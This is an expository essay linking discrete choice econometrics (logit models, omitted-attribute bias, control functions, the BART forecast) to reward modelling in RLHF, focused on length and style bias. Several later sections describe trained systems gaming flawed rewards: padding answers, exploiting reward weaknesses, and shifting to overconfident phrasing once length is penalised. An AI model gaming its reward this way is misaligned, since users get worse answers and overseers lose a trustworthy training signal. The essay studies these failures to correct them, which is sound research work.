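# What discrete choice econometrics teaches about attribute-based reward learning

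## Random utility models and linear reward models

Discrete choice models are statistical models of how people choose one option from a finite set, such as car, bus or train for the trip to work. Economists have fitted them since the early 1970s to estimate how much people care about each attribute, or measurable property, of an option, such as price or travel time. Reward learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from similar data. Developers collect human judgements about which of two outputs is better, fit a function called a reward model to those judgements, and then train an AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who compare the outputs are called annotators.

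Discrete choice econometrics and reward learning developed mostly apart but arrived at the same equation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the branches of the two fields that study sequences of decisions and find that both use the same formula for choice probabilities. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, introduce the reward model of RLHF as an application of discrete choice theory. Much of the remaining difference is vocabulary. Economists say "utility" where machine learning researchers say "reward", as Koyejo notes at the start of *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides. An "attribute" in economics is usually called a "feature" in machine learning. Economists have had some fifty years to find out where the equation fails, so the failures they have found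 are a natural place to start looking for problems in reward models.

### Utility with a random part

Suppose an annotator compares two answers, A and B, to the same question. A random utility model gives each answer a utility made of two pieces:

U(A) = V(A) + e(A), where V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + …

The x's are attributes of the answer, such as its accuracy and length. Each w is a weight, the amount one unit of the attribute adds to utility. V is the systematic part of utility, and e is a random part that differs from answer to answer and from one occasion to the next. The annotator picks whichever answer has the higher total utility.

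Researchers have long disagreed about where the randomness in these models comes from. The background paper for the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics, which Daniel McFadden shared for his work on these models, contrasts two interpretations. Psychologists, from Louis Thurstone in 1927 onwards, took choice itself to be probabilistic, so the same person may choose differently when shown the same pair again. McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic, and as random only to the analyst, because some of people's tastes and the options' properties go unrecorded. The algebra is the same under both interpretations, but the practical advice differs. Collecting more comparisons averages out the noise if annotators are merely inconsistent, but if the random part contains an unmeasured attribute, more comparisons of the same kind will not reveal it.

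### From Gumbel errors to the Bradley-Terry formula

Calculating choice probabilities requires specifying how the random parts of utility are distributed. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). It is used mainly because the integral for the choice probabilities then has an exact solution. Bierlaire's *Random utility theory* works through the two-option case in a few short steps.

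Write d for the systematic difference V(A) − V(B). The annotator picks A when e(B) is smaller than e(A) + d. Hold e(A) fixed at some value z for a moment. The probability that e(B) falls below z + d is then exp(−exp(−(z + d))), which equals exp(−K·exp(−z)) with K = exp(−d). Now let z vary again. The density of e(A) at z is exp(−z)·exp(−exp(−z)), so the overall probability of choosing A is the integral over all z of

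exp(−z) · exp(−(1 + K)·exp(−z)).

Substituting t = exp(−z) turns this into the integral of exp(−(1 + K)t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + K). Putting d back in gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)))) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))).

This is the binary logit. It follows more quickly from the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel draws is logistic, so the formula is the logistic curve evaluated at d. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* combines this property with the fact that the largest of several Gumbel draws is also Gumbel to extend the result to any number of options. The probability of an option is then exp(V) for that option divided by the sum of exp(V) over all options. This form restricts the odds between two options to be independent of what else is available. Normally distributed errors would give the probit model, whose choice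 probabilities have no closed form.

Statisticians knew the two-option logit formula before economists did. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for paired comparisons. Their model gives each item a positive strength, and an item's probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. This is the same as the logit formula when each strength equals exp(V). Two decades later, McFadden derived the logit from a theory of people maximising utility, which gave the weights an economic meaning.

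RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry form directly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the fitting step in statistical terms. Each record consists of a prompt, the answer the annotator preferred and the one they rejected. For any candidate reward function, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the annotator's choice. The developer picks the reward function that maximises the average log probability over all records. If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, only the difference in attributes between the two answers affects the probability, so fitting is an ordinary logistic regression on attribute differences. An econometrician estimating a binary logit from survey data would maximise the same expression.

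### What comparisons can pin down

In a small example, accuracy has weight 0.8 and length has weight −0.5, so annotators like accuracy and dislike length. Answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B and one unit longer. The systematic difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and annotators choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.574. Doubling both weights, to 1.6 and −1.0, raises the difference to 0.6 and the probability to 0.646.

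Two changes could produce the second figure. The annotators may care twice as much about everything, or they may care as much as before while the random part has shrunk. With a scale factor μ in the formula, the probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−μd)), and the standard deviation of each Gumbel error is π/(μ√6), about 1.28 when μ is 1 and 0.64 when μ is 2. Weights of 0.8 and −0.5 with μ = 2 give the same 0.646 as weights of 1.6 and −1.0 with μ = 1, and the two settings also give equal probabilities for every other pair. However many choices are collected, the data determine only the product of weight and scale, so analysts fix the scale by convention, usually at 1. As the Nobel Prize paper notes, an infinite scale removes the randomness, and annotators always choose the option with the higher V.

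The ratio of the weights is 0.8 to 0.5 in both accounts, so one unit of accuracy makes up for 1.6 units of length whatever the scale. This is why economists prefer to report ratios, often with money in the denominator. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) presents a commuting model for San Francisco with a coefficient of −0.0689 on a minute of walking and −0.0284 on cost, measured in minutes of the traveller's wage. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.43, so a minute of walking put these commuters off as much as losing 2.43 minutes' pay. This comparison needs no assumption about how noisy their choices were.

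The absolute level of utility also has no effect on choice probabilities. Adding 10 to the reward of both answers leaves the difference at 0.3 and the probability at 0.574, and any term that depends only on the question cancels for the same reason. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of the alternatives. Zeng and colleagues point out that obtaining a unique reward function requires fixing the reward of some reference option in advance.

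Comparisons also can't separate the weights of two attributes that always vary together. Suppose annotators see only pairs like the one above, where the more accurate answer is always one unit longer. A million such pairs would establish that A wins 57.4 per cent of the time, and hence that the two weights add up to 0.3. The weights could be 0.8 for accuracy and −0.5 for length, or 0.1 and 0.2, in which case annotators would like length. Adding pairs of equally accurate answers, one of them a unit longer, would settle the question. If the longer answer wins only 37.8 per cent of the time, the weight on length is −0.5. Economists who run choice surveys design the options to include this variation. In RLHF, the pairs usually come from whatever a language model happened to write, so attributes can move together without anyone having planned it. Liu and colleagues state the general rule geometrically: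 comparisons identify only those directions of the weight vector that affect reward differences.

### Named attributes and learned ones

Linear rewards appear in several areas of AI, and some resemble the economists' models more than others. The most similar are in robotics, where an engineer may specify a few features by hand, such as the distance between a robot's arm and the table or the speed of its movement, and use human comparisons only to fit the weights. Developers of language models do something similar when they score answers on named criteria, such as correctness and clarity, and take a weighted sum of the scores. In both cases, a person can read the list of attributes, dispute a weight, and notice if an attribute is missing.

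The reward models most common in RLHF are linear only in their final layer. A developer takes a trained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations for the prompt and answer together. Liu and colleagues list the length of the vector of activations for several older models, from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. Nobody chose these numbers as attributes or gave them names.

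In the econometric model, the attributes are fixed before estimation. A bus ride takes forty minutes whatever the analyst later concludes about the value of time. Developers of reward models generally train the entire network on the comparisons, so the fit adjusts both the weights and the features they multiply. The estimation is therefore a logistic regression on attribute differences only at the last layer, with all the layers below it held fixed.

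The individual weights in such a reward model have no meaning on their own. Applying the same rotation to the 768 coordinates of the internal vector and to the weights changes the individual weights but leaves the reward for every answer the same. The ratio of two weights is therefore an arbitrary result of training, whereas the ratio of the walking-time and cost weights in a model of commuters' choices estimates how much they would pay to walk less. To learn how the reward model trades accuracy against length, an analyst has to vary the answers and measure how the reward changes.

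Unlike a fixed list, however, a vector of several thousand numbers can carry information about tone, formatting or factual error that nobody thought to include. It can also carry properties that the developer would rather have kept out, and the developer has no list on which to spot them. The econometric results therefore need some care when applied to reward models of this kind. Results about differences and scale follow from the Bradley-Terry formula and hold for any reward function, but results about the bias in a particular weight require the weight to belong to an attribute that one can name.

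### The BART forecast

Economists trust short lists of named attributes partly because of one early test. In 1971 McFadden proposed forecasting travel demand from the choices of individual people. The standard tool of the time, the gravity model, predicted flows between zones of a city from their size and the travel time between them, and it was little help in planning a kind of transport that did not exist yet. The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was then under construction around San Francisco. McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before they could take the new trains to work, and estimated a logit model from their choices among car, carpool and bus. The team represented the train in the model by its attributes, such as time on board, amount of walking and fare. In 1975, with BART running, they interviewed the same people again.

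The official forecast predicted that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that his model predicted 6.3 per cent and the actual share was 6.2 per cent. The model's other predictions were reasonably close, though less accurate. It predicted 55.8 per cent driving alone and 14.9 per cent taking the bus, while the actual shares were 59.9 and 12.2 per cent.

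McFadden's famous comparison of a predicted BART share of 6.3 per cent with an actual share of 6.2 per cent leaves out people who walked to the station, though this is rarely mentioned. Train, who carried out the validation, fitted the model to 771 workers from before BART and applied it to a sample from afterwards. With all ways of reaching a station included, the model predicted a BART share of 12.3 per cent, against 6.8 per cent in the sample. Almost all of the error came from people walking to the station. The model predicted that 7.5 per cent of commuters would do so, but only four people, or 0.6 per cent, did. Train then removed those four people from the sample and walking to BART from everyone's options, and the remaining predictions came much closer. McFadden reports the results of this second comparison, added up by mode.

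Train tentatively identified two causes. The first was a data error in the simulated transport network, which made walking times to the bus too short. The second, more interesting cause was that walking to BART had drawbacks that no variable in the model measured. Lacking a better option, the team had assumed that these unmeasured properties were the same as for walking to a bus stop, but data from after the opening showed that they were significantly worse. McFadden concedes that the team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

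Even the uncorrected forecast of 12.3 per cent was closer to the actual figure than the official forecast, so the method deserved a good part of its reputation. But the test also shows that such a model is weakest on options that differ from those in the data in a way nobody recorded. It predicted badly for the one option of this kind, though it did well on those that resembled the options in the data.

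### Reading a fitted function and optimising it

Econometricians estimate weights to interpret them or to predict what people would do under changed conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of the Danish car market. Denmark has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and these have varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the market under other tax rates. Their forecast, which went to people who could challenge it, was that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off.

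A developer of AI systems estimates the function to maximise it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) contrasts a marketing analyst, who recovers customers' preferences to predict their response to a new offer, with a robotics engineer, who extracts a reward from expert pilots and gives it to a learning algorithm that will fly a helicopter. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the same division as one between an "inference culture" and a "control culture". The division is not sharp, since the Danish study also searched for better taxes, but that study compared a modest number of alternatives. A language model in training, by contrast, continually generates new answers, and each update makes those with a high reward more likely.

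That difference changes how much an error matters. If the true weight on length is −0.9 while the fitted model still has −0.5, the true difference in reward between the same two answers is −0.1, and A wins 47.5 per cent of comparisons where the model predicts 57.4. A forecaster is off by about ten percentage points, which would be tolerable in many applications. A system that picks the answer with the higher predicted reward produces A every time, even though most annotators would reject it.

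Optimisation also changes the options being scored. Suppose the annotators compared answers of between 100 and 400 words and preferred shorter ones. A linear reward keeps rising at the same rate as answers shrink to five words, because a weighted sum has no point at which an answer becomes too short. Training therefore pushes towards five-word answers, although the comparisons held no evidence about them. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate answers also favours those whose reward the model overstates. San Francisco's commuters did not use McFadden's equation to decide whether to walk to the station, so its errors did not affect their choices.

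Optimising a learned reward can still be a good idea. Rawat and Rust describe a route recommender that researchers built from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its reward function has 360 million parameters and reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But the recommender can only choose among existing roads, which is a much narrower set of options than the text a language model can write.

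A system that maximises the learned reward alone may drift far from its starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward, as Liu and colleagues warn. The standard precaution in RLHF is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a strength τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the solution Zeng and colleagues give for this kind of problem, the probability of each answer is its starting probability times exp(reward/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The logit formula used earlier to describe the annotator therefore also describes the trained system's behaviour.

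The scale, which an econometrician could set to 1 and ignore, now affects what the trained system writes. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and nothing else. With τ = 1 and the original weights, the trained system writes A 57.4 per cent of the time, exactly the share of comparisons that A wins. With τ = 0.1, the share rises to 95 per cent. Keeping τ = 0.1 but doubling the fitted weights, perhaps only because the annotators were more consistent, raises it to 99.8 per cent. The ratio of the weights is the same in all three cases, and an economist would draw the same conclusions about what the annotators value.

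## Missing attributes tied to measured ones: television prices and answer length

The San Francisco forecast failed where commuters disliked something about walking to the station that no variable recorded. A missing attribute causes wider errors when it is correlated with a measured one. The measured attribute's estimated weight then includes part of the missing attribute's effect, so it can be too large, too small or have the wrong sign. Economists usually encounter this problem with prices. In reward learning, the best-documented case is answer length.

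### Why cable customers seemed to like high prices

Good products tend to cost more, partly because quality is expensive to provide and partly because buyers will pay for it. An analyst who observes prices but not quality will find that expensive products sell better than their price would suggest, and will underestimate how much buyers dislike high prices. Petrin and Train (2003), in *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models*, describe the typical result as a price sensitivity biased towards zero. If quality matters enough, the estimate changes sign, and the model implies that people prefer higher prices.

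This happened with American television. Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, modelled the choices of 11,810 households in 172 local markets. Each household could use only an antenna, subscribe to basic cable, add a premium service such as HBO, or get a satellite dish. Basic cable cost about $28 a month on average, ranging from $16 to $45 across markets. The model included the number of channels and several other attributes of the service, but no measure of how good the programmes were.

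The model estimated a separate price weight for each of five income groups. Without a correction for missing quality, the weight was −0.0202 per dollar for the poorest group, households with incomes below $25,000, and positive for the top three groups, which made up 56 per cent of the households. The number of cable channels had a negative weight, as if viewers wanted fewer. After Petrin and Train corrected for the missing quality, all five price weights were negative, and the poorest group's was −0.1003, about five times as large as before. The weight on channels became positive but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

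The correction also changed the ratios between weights, because this kind of bias, unlike scale, does not cancel out of a ratio. In the uncorrected model, the option to buy pay-per-view programmes had a weight of 0.4315. Dividing that by the size of the price weight for the poorest households, 0.0202, implies that they would pay $21 a month for the option, while the corrected weights imply $6.

Petrin and Train (2006), in *Control Function Corrections for Unobserved Factors in Differentiated Product Models*, repeated the comparison for cars, cable television and margarine, and found that the uncorrected estimates understated how strongly buyers respond to price in all three. The consequences for policy can be large. Goolsbee and Petrin's *The Consumer Gains from Direct Broadcast Satellites* reports that ignoring unmeasured attributes and their link to prices overstates satellite buyers' gains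 by a factor of almost fifteen.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict in other settings. Firms may raise prices while they advertise, or advertise a sale, so leaving out advertising can bias the price weight in either direction. People who love the theatre may choose to live near one, which makes travel time look like more of a deterrent than it is.

### The control function, step by step

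Cable prices vary partly with the quality of the programmes in a particular town and partly for unrelated reasons, such as the company's costs. A control function separates these two sources of variation using an instrument, a variable that shifts the price but does not otherwise affect what households choose. Petrin and Train used the average price that the same company charged in its other markets, because a company with high costs will charge more everywhere, whatever it broadcasts in one town.

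The first step is an ordinary regression of price on the instruments and the measured attributes. Its residual is the part of the price these variables do not explain. If the regression predicts $28 for a package that costs $35, the residual is $7, and a likely reason is that the package has an attractive feature the analyst did not measure.

In the second step, the analyst estimates the choice model with both the actual price and the residual as attributes:

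V = α · price + λ · residual + the other weighted attributes

The residual stands in for the missing quality. α is then estimated from the variation in price that is unrelated to quality, so it measures the response to price alone. If this reasoning is right, λ should be positive. Petrin and Train estimated λ at 0.083 for basic cable and 0.093 for premium, each a little less than two standard errors from zero.

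The correction makes the estimate much less precise. The standard error of the price weight rose tenfold, from 0.0047 to 0.0471, which leaves a 95 per cent interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. Petrin and Train argue that the uncorrected model only appeared precise because it assumed that price was unrelated to anything unmeasured. As a check, they applied an older method, which gives every product in every market its own constant and then regresses the constants on price with instruments. It produced a price weight of −0.0922.

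That agreement is more reassuring about the algebra than about the instruments, which both methods use. Economists have long argued over using prices in other markets as instruments. If a company advertises nationally, demand and prices rise in all its markets together, so the instrument carries some of the influence it should exclude. When Petrin and Train used the average demographics of each area instead, the estimated price response became stronger, as one would expect if the original instruments had this flaw. Even the estimate of −0.10 may therefore be too close to zero.

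### When length stands in for quality

The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose annotators care only about an answer's quality, with a weight of 1, and not about its length. Suppose also that the differences in quality and length between the two answers in each pair, measured in standard deviations, correlate at 0.5 because better answers tend to be longer. The developer records length but has no measure of quality.

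A pair with a length difference of one standard deviation has, on average, a quality difference of 0.5, so length predicts the annotators' choices with a weight of nearly 0.5. The rest of the variation in quality, with a variance of 0.75, behaves like extra noise and shrinks the weight somewhat, as a missing attribute does even when it is unrelated to the measured ones. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the fitted weight on length is approximately

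0.5 / √(1 + 0.346 × 0.75) = 0.45

where 0.346 is a constant from the usual approximation of the logistic curve by a normal one. Annotators who mildly disliked length, with a weight of −0.2, would produce a fitted weight of 0.27. The sign would be wrong, as it was for the richer cable customers.

A weight of 0.45 on length best predicts which of two ordinary answers an annotator will pick, because longer answers in these data tend to be better. The weight becomes a problem when a developer trains a system on it. Padding an answer by one standard deviation without improving it raises its predicted share of wins from 50 to 61 per cent, while the actual share stays at 50. Length and quality were correlated among answers that nobody had written to be long, and a system rewarded for length will break that correlation by padding its answers.

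### Style in votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Its ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry regression with one strength for each language model. *Does style matter?* (2024), by the website's operators, LMSYS, added four attributes of the answers to this regression: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. It divided the difference in each attribute between the two answers by their sum, so that 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short, and then normalised the result. It also ran the regression with length alone and with formatting alone.

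| Attributes in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The weight on lists in the table is a clear example of the bias. It falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so more than two thirds of the apparent taste for lists was due to the length of the answers that contained them. The ranking also changed, with Grok-2-mini dropping from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

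Length itself may be a proxy for something else in the same way. The regression partly controls for this, because each language model's strength absorbs its average quality, much as the constants in the older economic method absorb the quality of each cable package. The weight on length therefore comes from variation between answers by the same models. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where explaining the steps makes a model's answer both longer and more likely to be right.

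Later rankings control for more attributes but still have this problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer took to load. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds a control for the answer's emotional tone, with the caveat that positive answers may also be better.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge, makes a similar adjustment. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a regression that predicts which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. The adjustment raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not adjust its ranking for length at the time, so the improvement suggests that the automatic judge favoured length more than people did, though it does not show that people were wrong to favour it.

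In some cases they probably were not. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted an economist's demand model to Arena votes and let the weights depend on the question. Bold text, tables and lists added most to utility when users were looking for information or practical guidance. For practical guidance, Caoui attributes 44 to 47 per cent of users' gains between 2024 and 2025 to tone, readability and formatting, and the rest to more capable models.

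The term "length bias" covers two different problems. In the first, the fitted weight on length is larger than the weight annotators give it, because length stands in for an attribute missing from the model. Economists face the same problem, and a better estimate solves it. In the second, annotators really do favour longer answers, and the developer thinks they shouldn't. The causal diagram in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes this second problem as an arrow directly from length to the annotator's label. An econometric correction would leave this preference in place because it is a real part of the annotators' utility, so a developer who wants to remove it has to decide whose judgement should count.

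### What happens when developers correct for length

Most corrections estimate how reward depends on length and then remove that dependence. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rises steeply with length among short answers, then flattens, and sometimes falls slightly among very long ones. They trained a small network to learn this curve and penalised the reward model for following it. Accuracy improved on pairs where annotators had chosen the shorter answer but fell on the 58 per cent of test pairs where they had chosen the longer one. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

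Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is harmless, because a model that ranked answers by length alone would score 100 per cent on those pairs. They are right about such a model, but the same loss would occur if some annotators had chosen the longer answer because it contained something they needed. Accuracy on these pairs can't distinguish the two explanations.

The trade-off is much larger in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), which tests corrections on RM-Bench. This benchmark sorts its pairs of answers by whether the better answer is also the more elaborately styled one. For the reward model FsfairX, a correction that estimates the effect of length by local regression raised accuracy from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborately styled. Accuracy fell from 88.4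 to 59.6 per cent on pairs where the better answer was more elaborately styled, and overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent.

Shinoda and colleagues instead propose finding the neurons in the reward model that correlate most with length and other stylistic attributes, and fixing their activations at typical values. These neurons make up less than 2 per cent of the total. This avoids the trade-off on RM-Bench, but mostly because it changes little there. FsfairX scored 49.0 per cent on the hard pairs and 88.9 per cent on the easy ones.

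Their training results depend heavily on the measure used. They used a second reward model, GRM, to label preference data and trained a Llama model on the labels. Adding a simple length penalty to GRM shortened the trained model's answers by 28 per cent. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5 to 44.5 per cent, while its ordinary win rate fell from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent. Whether the penalty helped depends on whether the extra length was useful, which the correction was supposed to determine.

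Some of these corrections would make a perfect reward model worse. In the earlier example, quality and length correlate at 0.5. If the reward equals quality exactly, regressing it on length still gives a slope of 0.5, because better answers tend to be longer. Subtracting 0.5 times length from this reward makes it misrank one pair in six, whereas the original misranked none. The corrected reward wrongly marks down answers that needed their length. Controlling for length is therefore correct if length is padding that happens to accompany quality, and wrong if answers need the length to be complete.

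Corrections for length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, instead marked down correct answers for being long.

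### Bias that moves elsewhere

Correcting one flaw in a reward may lead the trained system to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small Llama model. The researchers subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward, and trained the model with two strengths of the penalty and with none. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy on open-ended questions.

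A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 0.45 and confident phrasing a weight of 0.30. In the starting model's answers, both attributes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging takes up words. Under the formula for training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, with τ = 1, each attribute's average moves by its own weight plus the correlation times the other weight. Length rises by 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, and confidence by 0.30 − 0.225 = 0.075. If length is removed from the reward, length falls by 0.15 and confidence rises by 0.30. Confidence rises four times as much as before with the same weight because the reward for length no longer offsets part of the increase.

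Tests on a fixed set of answers will not reveal the problem. The standard correction estimates the weight on length in such a set and subtracts length's contribution from the reward. As Lamparth and colleagues note, this is a version of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the textbook result on removing one variable's contribution from a regression. By construction, the corrected reward shows no dependence on length in the same answers. But the trained system writes different answers, and length, confidence and quality are related differently in them.

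Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or lowered quality, even if the true reward of every answer is known. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out either failure. Researchers could rule out both by training a system on the corrected reward, or using that reward to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring the results for correctness and for other attributes such as confidence and flattery.

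### Finding an instrument for length

A control function for answer length needs a variable that changes how long answers are and affects annotators in no other way. Chatbot Arena's random choice of the two language models does not meet this requirement. It makes the choice of model independent of the user, and some models write longer answers than others, but models also differ in knowledge, tone and much else that users care about.

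A random instruction to write briefly or at length is a more promising instrument. In the running example, suppose that such instructions account for half the variance in length and do not affect quality. The first-stage regression separates the part of the length difference due to the instructions from the residual. When the choice model includes both length and the residual, length correctly gets a weight of zero and the residual gets about 0.92. But the instructions may affect quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out a caveat or a step in a proof. The instrument then fails for the same reason as the cable prices of a company that advertises nationally.

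Even with a perfect instrument, the control function can only correct a weight. That was enough for Petrin and Train, who wanted the price weight and used the residual to estimate it. But a developer who learns that the weight on length is zero still has no measure of quality, the missing attribute, to maximise. Rewarding the residual wouldn't help, because unexplained length signals quality only as long as nobody rewards it.

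Editing answers directly is usually the better approach because developers of language models, unlike a cable analyst, can change one attribute of a product and keep the rest the same. LMSYS names randomised trials of length and formatting as the next step for its ranking. Wu and Aji used an early form of this design in *Style Over Substance*, where people and language models judged answers with deliberate flaws.

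Wang and colleagues considered such counterfactual answers too hard to obtain, because they saw no easy way to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. They instead required the reward to have the same distribution for short and long answers. This condition is weaker than requiring the same reward for two versions of one answer, and a reward that measured quality perfectly would violate it whenever better answers are longer. More recent work has used language models to do the rewriting, as Fein and colleagues did with the padded mathematics answers.

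*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses lengthened and shortened rewrites to find the direction in a reward model's activations that corresponds to length, and does the same for other attributes. It then adjusts only the final layer of weights, choosing the adjustments separately for each new dataset. One test set consists of Chatbot Arena pairs in which style and the voter's preference conflict. Before adjustment, four of the five reward models scored below 37 per cent on these pairs, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The adjustments raised accuracy by an average of 18.0 percentage points there, and by 8.3 and 6.9 points on two other tests of bias. Such tests favour any method that weakens the influence of style, but *BiasReducer* also limited how much accuracy could fall on ordinary pairs. A language model that judged the trained systems found their answers less verbose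 and about as good.

Edited pairs have two limitations. First, a rewrite changes more than its target, and all the rewrites may share traces of the model that produced them. BiasReducer includes a separate term to absorb such shared changes. Second, the pairs show how much people like padding only if people choose between the original and the padded version. If the developer decides in advance that both versions deserve the same reward, as Fein and colleagues did, the developer is setting a standard, not measuring people's tastes. Few would object to that standard for correct answers to school mathematics problems, but some users may want the longer version of travel advice.

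The editor must also choose whether to vary length through padding (the same content in more words) or through steps that the argument needs, which annotators have good reason to reward. A single weight on length combines the two in whatever proportion they occur in the data.

### Can a model that learns its own attributes omit one?

One could argue with some justification that a neural reward model avoids the economists' problem because it learns its own features from the comparisons and so omits nothing. At a correlation of 0.5 between quality and length, the better answer is the shorter one in a third of all pairs. A network whose features captured quality exactly would learn from those pairs to give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, without an instrument.

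However, quality is much harder for a network to compute than length. Suppose the network's best internal measure of quality contains an error with the same variance as quality. Fitting on both this measure and length gives the measure a weight of 0.40 and length a weight of 0.27. Length still helps to predict choices because it carries information about quality that the measure misses. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.27 more precise. Wang and colleagues also classify such correlations as errors that more data cannot reduce.

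In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. The longer one used bold type and attributed the change to an invented "autumn hormone", yet it received a slightly higher reward than the short, correct one. The text contained the information needed to reject the longer explanation, but the model's features evidently did not capture that information well enough to outweigh the formatting.

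Even with perfect features, we cannot learn which of two attributes determines a choice if the two always occur together, as accuracy and length did in an earlier example. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every comparison, the annotator sees a large red box and a small blue one, and prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these choices without error by using colour alone. If later given a small red box and a large blue one, it may choose the small one. This confusion arises even though neither attribute is missing in the econometric sense, since the network can compute both colour and size.

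Some researchers try to separate the features during training. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation into a causal part and a non-causal part. The causal part determines the reward, and a second network must be unable to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. They report that the resulting rewards are less sensitive to length. But both criteria concern prediction, and length does predict which answer people prefer in most preference data, so the criteria alone don't assign length to the non-causal part.

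Hwang and colleagues instead have annotators give a short reason for each choice, such as that the arm picked up the large box. Training then pushes the reward model to account for the choice using features related to that reason. When conditions changed and the old correlations no longer held, these reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The method depends on annotators knowing and reporting why they made each choice. This is easy with boxes, but someone swayed by an answer's length may sincerely believe they chose it because it was thorough.

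## Missing attributes unrelated to measured ones: shrunken weights and a robot arm

Answer length misleads a reward model because it is correlated with quality. But annotators may also care about something unrelated to every attribute the developer recorded, such as whether an answer's tone suits them. Leaving out such an attribute makes the other estimates in a linear regression less precise without biasing them, but in a logit it shrinks every weight towards zero.

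### Why the weights shrink

Suppose that accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and that answer A is always one unit more accurate than answer B. Tone, which is unrelated to accuracy, adds 1 to A's utility advantage in half of the pairs and subtracts 1 in the other half. If annotators could report utility differences as numbers, they would report 1.8 for half of the pairs and −0.2 for the rest, apart from noise. The average is 0.8, so a linear regression would recover the weight on accuracy without any information about tone.

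But annotators report only which answer they prefer. The logit formula implies that A wins 85.8 per cent of the pairs where tone favours it and 45.0 per cent of the others, or 65.4 per cent overall. If tone did not matter, A would win 69.0 per cent. A favourable tone raises A's share by 17 percentage points while an unfavourable one lowers it by 24, because the logistic curve flattens as the probability approaches one. A developer who knows only about accuracy fits an accuracy weight of 0.64 to the overall share.

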